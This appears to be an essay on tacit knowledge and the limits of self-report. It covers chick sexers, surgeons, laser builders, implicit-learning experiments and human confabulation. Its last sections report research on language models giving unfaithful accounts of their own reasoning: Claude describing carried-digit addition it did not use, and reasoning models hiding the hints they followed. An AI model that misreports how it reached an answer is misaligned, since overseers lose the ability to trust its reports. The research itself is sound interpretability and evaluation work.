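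Sexing day-old chicks seemed just the kind of skill Polanyi meant. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but the comb and other obvious signs appear only after about a month. In the late 1920s people in Japan found a way to tell much earlier. The sexer squeezes open the chick's vent and looks for about half a second at a bead the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98 per cent right. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers say they have no idea, in many cases, how they decide. One said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

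The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to find the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of 18 pictures, without success. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he and Shiffrar then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of this difference.

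Biederman and Shiffrar put instructions for sexing chicks on a single sheet that took about a minute to read. Readers had to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look for a swelling between their ends or just above them. A swelling that was round like a ball or a watermelon meant a male, and a pointed or flattish one meant a female.

Biederman and Shiffrar then showed the 18 pictures to 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. Half of these novices read the sheet before sorting the pictures again in a different order, and the other half sorted them again without reading it. Five professional sexers, four of them retired, sorted the same pictures. Because the pictures showed rare and difficult types, Biederman and Shiffrar also worked out how well each group would do if the types were as common as in real flocks.

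| Who sorted the pictures | Correct on the 18 pictures | Expected with the usual mix of types |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, first attempt | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after reading the sheet | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

Seeing the pictures twice did not help, since novices without the sheet went from 59 to 54 per cent. The sheet also changed which pictures people got wrong. Before novices read it, how hard they found each picture correlated only weakly with how hard the professionals found it (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, as one would expect if the sheet described the feature the professionals were using.

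The novices did not become better sexers than the professionals in a minute. Professionals work with live birds and can squeeze a doubtful bead to see how its shape changes, which they can't do with a picture. All five professionals got one female wrong because the angle of the photograph made a hollow bead look as if it bulged. The novices also never had to handle a chick. An accuracy of 90 per cent is also far too low for the job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and deducted 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97 per cent of the time to earn anything. At 90 per cent, a sexer would have owed the hatchery $2.60 for every hundred chicks.

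Most of the sexers' long training goes into closing that last gap. They estimated that they needed about 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent accuracy, and then years to learn the rare types, whose bead shape is hard to make out. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that an album of these types, with the important features marked, would speed up this learning. They did not test the album, so the experiment does not show how much of the remaining skill words and pictures would convey.

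Even so, the experiment counts heavily against Polanyi's claim about recognition, because much of a skill famous for being impossible to put into words fitted on one sheet of paper. When asked how they decided, the sexers could say little, but Carlson could answer a narrower question about where he looked. Some sexers could also say that males were "round" and females "pointy," so the legend exaggerates their inability to explain. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference during their training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results.

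Horsey offers a reason why experts feel they simply see the answer. Most people feel they recognise written words whole. But when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows," which sounds like "rose," they often said yes. They must have turned the letters into sounds without noticing. Similarly, sexers may use particular features of the bead while feeling that they use none.

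### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons, unlike chick sexers, who rarely have to explain anything, must explain what they do because they train other surgeons, and an omission may matter to a patient. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three specialists at the University of Southern California teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, to trainees who had seen few of them. The specialists' department considered all three outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible.

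Afterwards the researchers used cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods for breaking an expert's work into steps and decisions. The interviewer went through each film with the surgeon and asked what they had been deciding and why. The researchers used the answers to list 26 essential steps, such as getting the camera past each bend in the bowel, and the critical decisions, such as how hard one can push without causing harm. Then they checked how much of this each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

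| Surgeon | Steps where the surgeon said what to do | Steps where the surgeon said how to do it | Critical decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The difference between saying what to do and saying how to do it matters to a learner. A trainee who is told only that the camera must now pass a bend learns where the difficulty is but not how to overcome it.

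These figures have several weaknesses. There were only three surgeons, and one analyst did all the interviews. No standard list existed, so the lists came from the same surgeons' answers. The percentages also cover only what the surgeons said during the procedure, while looking after a patient. The researchers later asked them to describe the procedure again in full, and report that the surgeons still left things out, but give no separate figures.

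*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) dealt with some of this. It reports what three experts said when they taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. This time the researchers interviewed three other surgeons to help build the standard list. On average the teachers omitted 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge on it, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They said how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time. When interviewed, the teachers described 44 per cent of the list unprompted and 66 per cent after more specific questions. Some of the missing third may be steps that these particular surgeons do differently or skip.

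Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged artery in the thigh. Surgeons who worked from memory omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. Others had surgical instruments and visual aids in front of them, and those who used them heavily described the steps more completely, much as Lawson's non-experts did better with a bicycle in view. One randomly chosen surgeon went through cognitive task analysis and gave a fuller account than the others, but a single interview is weak evidence for comparing methods.

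Filling the gaps in experts' explanations seems to help learners. *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare* (Clark, 2014) estimates that teaching based on cognitive task analysis improves learning by an average of 45 per cent over teaching based on current methods of analysing tasks. Clark advocates the method, but *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* attributes most of the advantage to the more specific information from the interviews, and less to how designers present the lesson. If so, experts omit knowledge that beginners need.

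### Why practised skills drop out of speech

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to practice. Beginners hold the steps in mind as facts and carry them out one at a time. A learner driver thinks of pressing the clutch, moving the lever and releasing the clutch. After some years these merge into "changing down," which the driver does while talking about something else. People can easily report what they attend to, but practised steps no longer need attention. Decisions become automatic in the same way, so a surgeon who feels resistance and eases off may decide too quickly to notice. Turning attention back to the steps can even spoil the performance, and Polanyi mentions pianists who paralyse themselves by concentrating on their fingers.

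Sullivan and colleagues' conclusion that experts have "literally lost access" to these steps and decisions is too strong, since the surgeons supplied them in the interviews. But the surgeons may not have remembered every step and decision. A surgeon who watches a film of their own hands can work out what they must have been doing, as an observer would.

People may learn some skills without ever being able to explain them. Vanderbilt University (2013) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Gordon Logan and colleagues had 24 skilled typists learn a keyboard with rearranged letters. Once the typists were reasonably good at it, they could place an average of only 17 letters correctly on a blank keyboard. If typists learn the positions consciously and forget them with practice, they should have remembered more so soon after learning. Logan concluded that typists don't consciously learn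 the positions in the first place. Surgeons start from lectures and textbooks, so they probably lose an ability to explain that they once had. Chick sexers learn mainly by sorting birds and finding out whether they were right, so they may never have had that ability. Psychologists have since produced this kind of learning in the laboratory.

### A laser that nobody built from the papers alone

Written instructions can fail even when the writers are physicists whose job includes describing their equipment. In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to make them more powerful. An electric current excites the gas, but at high pressure the current tends to collapse into a single spark. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending pulses across the laser that were too short for a spark to form. In 1970 it announced the TEA ("transversely excited, atmospheric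 pressure") laser.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. Laboratories learned by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff with one that had a working laser. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser failed.

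Some of this was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done it, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they thought to ask about.

But the builders also did not know which details mattered. One laser worked because of a property of its transformer that everyone at the time thought insignificant. Another design needed carefully shaped electrodes. The laboratory that developed it passed on equations for the shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make, but another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well.

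In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins later divided what people know but don't say into three kinds, based on why they don't say it. Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could describe if they made the effort. It includes the physicists' secrets and the shape of the chick's bead, although it took an outsider to describe the bead. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in one. Cyclists need it in traffic to judge how other road users will interpret a glance or a wobble.

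Relational knowledge has merely gone unsaid, while Collins thinks the other two kinds resist being put into words. Someone has stated the correct rule for balancing a bicycle, but a person who learns it still falls off. In chick sexing, a correct description gave novices much of the ability. So "resist" can mean either that nobody can describe a skill or that the description wouldn't help a person who read it, and both are worth checking when experts can't explain what they do. In 1971 nobody could yet check whether a full description would help people build a TEA laser, because the papers left things out, including some that the builders had not yet discovered.

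### Do these experts understand what they do?

Being right 98 per cent of the time is only one of the abilities that normally show understanding. Sexers are also good at judging their own errors. They know when they are unsure, and ask colleagues to look at a doubtful chick, or cut it open to check. All five professionals said they resisted the temptation to call a doubtful chick female because the tray already held too many males. If they mistrusted their sorting, they went through the whole batch again. But nothing in the interviews shows that they knew why the bead differs between the sexes, or could have predicted how it would look in another kind of bird.

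Some philosophers would therefore say that a sexer has a reliable skill but no understanding. On Alison Hills's account, a person who understands why something is so can give the reason and draw conclusions from it, but a sexer who "just sees" a cockerel has no reason to offer. This would matter if a hatchery switched to a breed in which some females had bulging beads. A sexer who knew that they relied on the bulge could work out what had gone wrong, but one who did not would only notice more mistakes. Horsey tells of a group of bird-watchers, who often identify birds by their overall look, failing to recognise a distant wader. When it came close, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

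Polanyi took the opposite view. He thought tacit knowing can be equated with understanding, as long as understanding includes the practical grasp people show in a skilled performance. The chick sexer then understands by definition, so the disagreement is partly about a word. It matters less if we ask what else each expert can do, because the answer differs from one expert to another.

The surgeons do much better than the sexers by this standard. The critical decisions in a colonoscopy include judging whether the patient is tolerating the procedure and recognising when the camera is hard to move forward. To make them well, a surgeon has to anticipate what will happen and notice what is going wrong. The surgeons could also give many of their reasons when asked the right questions. Their incomplete teaching does not show that they failed to understand colonoscopy, though a trainee who relied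 on it might well fail to understand the procedure.

The laser builders are harder to classify. One told Collins that he had four theories of how his laser worked, and that they contradicted each other. Yet people who had built such lasers could sometimes see what made another one work, as a Canadian scientist did with the transformer, so they understood something about what the laser depended on without being able to explain why. They could also be wrong about this even when their own laser worked, as the laboratory that passed on the equations for the electrodes was about how exact the parts had to be. Asking its scientists more questions would only have produced the same mistake, which was discovered because somebody else tried a banister rail.

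## Learning to run a simulated sugar factory without being able to say how

Surgeons and chick sexers had years of practice before anyone asked them to explain what they did. In a 1984 laboratory study, the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent taught people to run an imaginary sugar factory on a computer, to compare what the learners could do at each stage with what they could say about how they did it.

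### How the factory works

On each turn the player types a number from 1 to 12, which stands for hundreds of workers. The computer then shows how much sugar the factory has made, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. The player has to reach 9,000 tons and stay there. Nobody tells the player how workers and sugar are related, but Dienes and Fahey, in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, give the rule. With workers *W* in hundreds and sugar *P* in thousands of tons,

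*P*new = 2*W* − *P*old + *N*,

where *N* is a random term that is −1, 0 or 1. If the formula gives less than 1 or more than 12, the output is 1 or 12.

Suppose the factory starts at an output of 6 and the random term is always 0. A player who sets the workforce at 7 gets 2 × 7 − 6 = 8. The player keeps it at 7, and output drops to 2 × 7 − 8 = 6. The player then raises it to 8 and gets 2 × 8 − 6 = 10. Any output within one unit of the target counts as a hit, so the first and third turns succeed, but the second fails even though the workforce was the same as on the first.

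The best workforce is halfway between the current output and the target of 9. At an output of 6 that is 7.5, so both 7 and 8 work. If a player starts at 6 and always employs 9, which seems more natural because it matches the target, the output alternates between 12 and 6, and only the random term can bring it near the target.

Berry and Broadbent also disguised the same equation as a conversation. The player chose an attitude towards a "computer person", which replied with an attitude of its own. The player's goal was to keep the computer person "very friendly".

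### Practice and instruction

In the first experiment, people played two blocks of 30 turns and hit the target significantly more often in the second. Berry and Broadbent also gave them written questions about the system, such as what the next output will be if the workforce is 6, the output is 6 and the next workforce is 9 (about 12). Players answered these questions no better after two blocks than after one. Dienes and Berry (1997) report in *Implicit learning* that when Berry and Broadbent asked players to write down how they had controlled the system, many protested that they were "unable to put it into words".

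In another experiment, two groups each played two sets of turns, and between the sets one group also received a detailed explanation that amounted to the equation in words. That group answered more questions correctly than the other but hit the target no more often.

This is a double dissociation, because practice improved only control of the factory and instruction improved only answers to questions about it. Both measures concern the same equation, so the difference cannot come from one subject being harder than another. But this is a weaker kind of double dissociation than one in which two people each outperform the other on a different task. A single scale of knowledge could produce it if control improved early and then levelled off, while answers improved only later.

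Two other findings make a single scale less likely. Berry and Broadbent found that players controlled the system better when they were given the explanation and also had to think aloud while playing, so control had not reached its limit. Players who controlled the system better also tended to answer fewer questions correctly. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) reports that nine of the ten correlations in the 1984 experiments were negative, with an average of −0.31, though only one was significantly below zero on its own.

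Players who received the explanation could repeat the rule but probably did not consult it while they played, much as Lawson knew how much her diving belts weighed but did not use that knowledge before she jumped in. Thinking aloud may have made players apply the rule on each turn. In the 1984 experiments, thinking aloud without the explanation improved neither players' control nor their answers. But McGeorge and Burton (1989), in *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance*, found that thinking aloud could help, and that a graph of the system's behaviour also helped. They suggest that earlier studies missed the benefit of thinking aloud because their players already had a graph.

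### Did the questions ask for what players knew?

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed experiments that seemed to show unconscious learning and proposed two tests for them. The "information criterion" requires researchers to ask people about the knowledge that guides their performance. The "sensitivity criterion" requires questions that can detect all the relevant conscious knowledge.

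An experiment from the 1950s illustrates the first criterion. Researchers asked people to say any words they liked, and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People said more plural nouns without being able to report why, which looked like unconscious learning. In 1961 Don Dulany showed that the participants had formed a conscious but wrong theory, that the murmur rewarded them for staying on one topic. Someone who says "emeralds" and stays on the topic is likely to say "rubies" next, which is also a plural noun. The participants knew what rule they were following, but the researchers had asked about a different one.

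The sugar factory may have the same problem. When answering the questions, players predict the output from a given workforce, but when running the factory, they start with an output and must choose a workforce. Shanks and St. John suggest that players learn separate pairs of situations and responses, such as "at 6, employ 8". These pairs would improve players' control of the factory without helping them answer questions about the rule. Learning the rule would help with the questions but would not give players the pairs. On this view, players may be aware of the pairs and might report them if asked.

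Written questions may also fail the sensitivity criterion, because they take away most of the cues, such as the screen and keyboard, that help players remember what to do. People often recognise things that they cannot recall. Scores on these questions may hide progress too. Shanks and St. John report that Sanderson (1989), in *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, found that people's answers about a simulated transport system changed a great deal with practice but became only slightly more accurate overall.

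These criticisms are aimed only at the claim that people learn unconsciously. Shanks and St. John accept that people can learn something and still be poor at putting it into words, but they deny that this shows a second, unconscious learning system.

### Teaching a newcomer

Researchers can ask players to teach someone else, which tests what they can explain without relying on the experimenter's questions. Shanks and St. John recommended this, and Stanley and colleagues had already tried it in 1989 with both the factory and the simulated person. After every ten turns, players gave complete instructions for the task, and newcomers then tried to follow them.

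Some players suddenly improved, but Dienes and Berry report that these players' instructions helped newcomers only if given about four blocks, or 40 turns, after the improvement.

The players' explanations may also have left out what they relied on. Some gave general advice, such as being polite to the computer person if you want it to be polite. Stanley and colleagues thought that people offer such everyday ideas because they are easier to express than memories of particular turns. McGeorge and Burton turned players' reported strategies into computer programs where they could, and ran them. Only about a third of the players had described a strategy that did at least as well as they had.

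### Remembering particular situations

Buchner and colleagues, including Berry herself, found a simpler explanation for the negative correlations. They described the factory as a table with a row for each of the 12 possible outputs, a column for each of the 12 workforce sizes, and the next output in each of the 144 cells. Good players stay near the target, so they see far fewer different cells than poor players do. The written questions sample the whole table, so poor players may answer more of them correctly simply because they have seen more of the answers.

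To test this, Buchner and colleagues had 38 students in Bonn play two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who had seen more cells tended to hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) but answer more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between hits and correct answers was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. But the students seemed to fall into two groups. The correlation was −0.73 for 28 of them and 0.61 for the other ten, who had either learned very little or done well at both tasks. Buchner and colleagues formed these groups from the same scores they then correlated, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

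In a second experiment with 81 students, some kept the same target for three blocks and others got a new one for each block. The students with changing targets saw more cells, 39.5 on average against 31.1, but answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 out of 24 against 9.7. Buchner and colleagues had expected the reverse. They suggest that these students had seen too many cells to remember them well.

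Dienes and Fahey (1995) tested whether players remember situations or learn a rule. They trained people on the factory, then described hypothetical situations, such as an output of 8,000 tons after employing 400 workers, and asked them what to do next. Players did no better than chance in situations they had not met during training, but where they had once chosen well, they tended to make the same choice again. Dienes and Fahey concluded that players build up something like a "look-up table" of responses that worked before. The computer person task gave the same results.

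In a later experiment, Dienes and Fahey asked 20 people to play 80 turns, and their average number of hits rose from 8.2 in the first 40 turns to 13.0 in the second 40. The players then saw all 12 levels of output, chose a workforce for each, and separately said whether they remembered seeing that level in training. They chose correctly for 26 per cent of the levels they had seen in training and 7 per cent of the others. The formula makes one or two of the 12 possible workforces right at any output, so a random choice would succeed about one time in eight, which suggests that the players had learned a little.

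Players were not detectably better at choosing the right workforce for levels they recognised. Dienes and Fahey therefore think that players use their memories without consciously recalling them. Squire and Frambach found that people with amnesia at first learned these control tasks as well as other people did, which fits this view. But the 12 levels differ only in a number, and a test on so few items might miss a modest link between recognising a level and choosing correctly.

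Many later researchers adopted the idea that players store situations with their responses, and *Applying Mathematical Optimization Methods to an ACT-R Instance-Based Learning Model* uses it to build a computer model of the player. But players may not need to remember situations to get a reasonable score. Buchner and colleagues simulated players who chose 8, 9 or 10 at random on every turn, whatever the output. These simulated players hit the target on an average of 9.8 of 30 turns, while the Bonn students managed about 9 in their second block. So a moderate score is weak evidence of skill, let alone of understanding, though Berry and Broadbent's players scored somewhat higher than the Bonn students.

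### Are there two learning systems?

If people have one conscious learning system and one unconscious one, a distracting task should interfere with the first more than the second. In 1988 Hayes and Broadbent tested this with two versions of the computer person. In the easy version, its attitude depended on what the player had just done, and players could describe this accurately. In the other version, its attitude depended on what the player had done one turn earlier, and players described this very poorly.

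Hayes and Broadbent then changed the rule partway through. Players who did nothing else coped worse with the change in the second version, while those who had to call out random letters or digits as they played coped worse in the easy version, as one would expect if the distraction had occupied the conscious system. But when Green and Shanks repeated the experiment in 1993, the change affected both versions about equally, with or without the distraction. They suggested that Hayes and Broadbent had included people who had learned very little before the rule changed.

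### Strings of letters

Research on artificial grammars, which Arthur Reber began in the 1960s, raises the same questions. Reber had people memorise strings of letters, such as MTTV and VXM, that followed hidden rules about which letters could come next. He then told them that there were rules, but not what they were, and asked them to judge whether new strings followed them. People could not state the rules, but they judged 79 per cent of the strings correctly according to Shanks and St. John, or 69 per cent according to Dienes and Berry, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

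They may not have learned the rules either. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, argued that people mostly learn which pairs of letters occur. Shanks and St. John report that participants in that study easily rejected strings containing a forbidden pair, but were much worse at rejecting strings made of permitted pairs in a forbidden order. Participants also recognised the pairs when they saw them, so they were aware of the relevant knowledge, though an experimenter who asked only about rules would have missed it.

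Altmann and colleagues showed people strings of letters that followed a set of rules, then played them sequences of tones, some of which followed the same rules with a tone in place of each letter. People judged which sequences followed the rules about 5 percentage points better than chance, although they had never heard the tones in training. Knowledge of letter pairs cannot explain this result. They must have learned something about the order that did not depend on the letters, such as where repetitions may occur.

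### Right answers that feel like guesses

Dienes and Berry accept that people can usually reveal what they know about a grammar when researchers ask specific enough questions. They reply to Shanks and St. John that people may still not know that they know it. They propose two signs of this, which are doing better than chance while believing one is guessing, and being as confident when wrong as when right.

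*Unconscious knowledge* cites an experiment with artificial grammars in which ten people classified 65 per cent of items correctly when they said they were literally guessing. Chan found that people who had memorised strings from such a grammar were hardly more confident in their right judgements than in their wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy. For people who had searched for rules, the correlation was 0.54, although they were no more accurate. So equally accurate people can differ in how well they can tell which of their judgements are right.

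This reply redefines "unconscious", and Shanks and St. John's case against the stricter meaning still stands. But the reply matters outside the laboratory, because people who believe they are guessing will not volunteer what they know, and an examiner who relies on their confidence will underestimate them.

Researchers have not settled whether implicit learning exists at all, and *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* (2020) still refers to doubts about it. Researchers also measure awareness in different ways. According to *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions*, some ask factory players about their strategy, while others ask open questions or have them predict outputs from a list of choices. The size of the gap between skill and verbal knowledge seems to depend on the question, so results from different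 methods are hard to compare.

### What the skilled player understands

Most skilled players of the sugar factory know what to do in some situations but do not understand how the factory works. They can often hit the target from outputs where they have succeeded before, but elsewhere they do no better than chance. They also predict its output badly, and their early instructions do not help a newcomer. Surgeons could supply many of their missing reasons when an interviewer asked the right questions, but a player who remembers only particular turns cannot give the equation, whatever the interviewer asks. A player's failure to explain the factory is therefore fair evidence that they do not know the rule, but not that they cannot run the factory.

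The players who received the explanation had the opposite gap, like the physics students who could state Newton's third law. They could answer questions about the system, but this knowledge did not help them run it until they also thought aloud. The few Bonn students who did well at both tasks are the most likely to have understood the factory.

Players can also understand a small part of how the factory works. Buchner and colleagues noticed that students given changing targets often answered correctly when a question involved the largest or smallest workforce, even for outputs they had never seen. These students had worked out that employing 12 always gives an output of about 12, and employing 1 always gives about 1.

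Changing the target is a good way to test whether a player knows the rule or only remembers what worked before. Suppose the target drops from 9 to 4 when the output is 10. A player who knows the halfway rule sets the workforce to 7 and gets 2 × 7 − 10 = 4. A player who remembers only what used to lead to 9 has to start again. In the second block of Buchner and colleagues' experiment, students with a new target hit it on 6.4 of 20 turns, almost as often as students who had kept the old one (6.6). So they had not started from nothing, but they may have managed this without knowing the rule, by remembering which workforce led to which output or by getting used to the game. By the third block, students who had kept their target hit it 7.8 times, compared with 6.3 for those whose target had changed, so at least some of what they had learned was specific to that target.

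## Reasons people and language models give for their own answers

Players can be asked how the sugar factory works or how they chose the workforce on their last turn. Only the second question is about the players themselves, but people easily confuse the two kinds of question because the same words can answer both.

Suppose a pupil works out that 36 + 59 is 95 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1. When a teacher asks for an explanation, the pupil says that 6 and 9 make 15, so you write 5 and carry 1, and that 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9. This correctly explains why the answer is 95, but it is a false self-report, meaning a false account of how the pupil reached the answer.

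### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence that people misreport their own reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977). *Telling More Than We Can Know* describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. In a later account, Wilson and Nisbett wrote that people had praised such things as the knit, sheerness or workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

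Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When someone asks them why they chose something, they pick a plausible cause, using general theories about why people behave as they do. They might say they chose a pair of stockings for its workmanship, for example, because its position on the right does not seem a plausible reason. Such reports are sometimes correct, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

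In a more direct test of this, they asked 152 students to read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect when they saw it afterwards, so an outsider could have guessed what the readers reported.

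### Were people really wrong about their reasons?

Some of the people in these studies may have been right about their reasons. In one experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They gave reasons such as that their mother used Tide. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. So about half of the students who gave it would have done so anyway, and their mother's detergent may well have been the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may often have been right to think that something else mattered more than the factor being tested. They also accept that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

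Other psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also reanalysed an experiment by Nisbett and a colleague with different statistical tests, and found clear evidence that its participants had access to their reasons.

In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a way to tell which verbal reports to trust. People can report accurately what they are attending to, especially if they think aloud during the task or answer immediately after it. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 aloud, for instance, reports numbers they are holding in mind. But people who are asked afterwards why they did something often have to infer the answer. On this view, the shoppers could not have reported the effect of position, because they never attended to it.

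*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that many readers of the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may have compared the pairs, felt that the last pair was softest, and chosen it for that reason. If so, the shopper described the decision correctly, even though the pair's position made it feel softest.

That defence doesn't work for a later experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Most people did not notice the swap, and many gave reasons for a choice they had never made. For example, a man who had chosen a dark-haired woman might say, when handed a photograph of a blonde, that he preferred blondes.

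People can therefore invent reasons without knowing it, but these experiments do not show how often they do so in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and in 2002 Wilson conceded that their original claims had gone too far.

### Children who found a shortcut before they reported it

In 1998 the psychologists Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern reported a study in which German second-graders repeatedly solved problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. A child can add 24 and then subtract it, or notice that the 24s cancel and answer 18 at once. Siegler and Stern timed each answer and asked the child how they had found it.

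Most children needed many seconds to do the sums but only a few to use the shortcut. Before they first reported using the shortcut, almost nine in ten children answered too quickly to have done the sums, yet they still said that they had added and subtracted. Most of them described the shortcut correctly soon afterwards.

A fast answer is only indirect evidence of how a child solved a problem, but a sudden large drop in solving time is hard to explain unless the child changed methods. If these children did, they described a correct method that they were no longer using. A teacher who believed them would have concluded that they had not yet noticed that adding and subtracting the same number changes nothing, when they were already relying on that fact.

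### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

Inside the model, they found two paths working at the same time. One treated the problem as adding something near 36 to something near 60, and estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, with something like a memorised addition table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

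The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where Claude gave its explanation, and found the same paths. So Claude had not switched to longhand addition even when someone was going to ask how it got the answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but developed its own method for producing sums during training, without being shown how. This could explain why its explanation differs from its method.

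### How the researchers traced the sum

A language model contains many small calculating units called neurons. Each one typically takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes how to build a "replacement model", which imitates the original but uses more easily interpreted parts, called features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Only a few are active at any time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 9.

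To find out what the features do when the model adds, Lindsey and colleagues gave it all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, they then worked backwards from the answer to find which features had contributed to it, and dropped those that had little effect. This gave them a diagram of the two paths.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers also had to test their findings on Claude itself, by suppressing or swapping features and checking whether its answers changed as expected. In one test, Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

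The method can miss a good deal. The replacement model does not copy Claude perfectly, and nobody can interpret the activity it fails to reproduce. The method also takes as given how Claude moves information from one word to another, so it does not explain why Claude attends to particular digits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Their experiments are good evidence that the two paths help to produce the answer, but weaker evidence that nothing resembling carrying happens as well.

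Claude and the German children each described a correct method that a teacher could use in class, but apparently not the one they had used. The children had recently used the method they described, though, and most of them soon corrected their reports. Claude's explanation is more like those of the *Rabbit, Run* readers, because anyone who knew how schools teach addition could have guessed it without watching Claude add.

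### How often do models describe themselves accurately?

In 2025 Anthropic tested how often reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers added a hint about the answer to each question, then checked whether models that used the hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models no longer follow such hints, which makes the test less useful for them.

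*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested models' explanations without tricking the models. The researchers asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each one. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. Seeing the explanation removed between 11 and 37 per cent of their errors. A 30 per cent reduction would mean, for example, 79 correct predictions out of 100 instead of 70. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that had made the same decision.

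Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predicting model got the next decision wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that when the numbers are equal it is better not to take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

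An explanation can pass this kind of test without describing what happens inside the model. Someone who believed that Claude adds by carrying the 1 could use that belief to predict all of its correct sums. The test shows whether explanations reveal the pattern in a model's decisions, which is often what a doctor or a bank would want to know. To check whether an explanation describes the internal cause, researchers need to know that cause independently.

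### Reporting preferences that researchers put there

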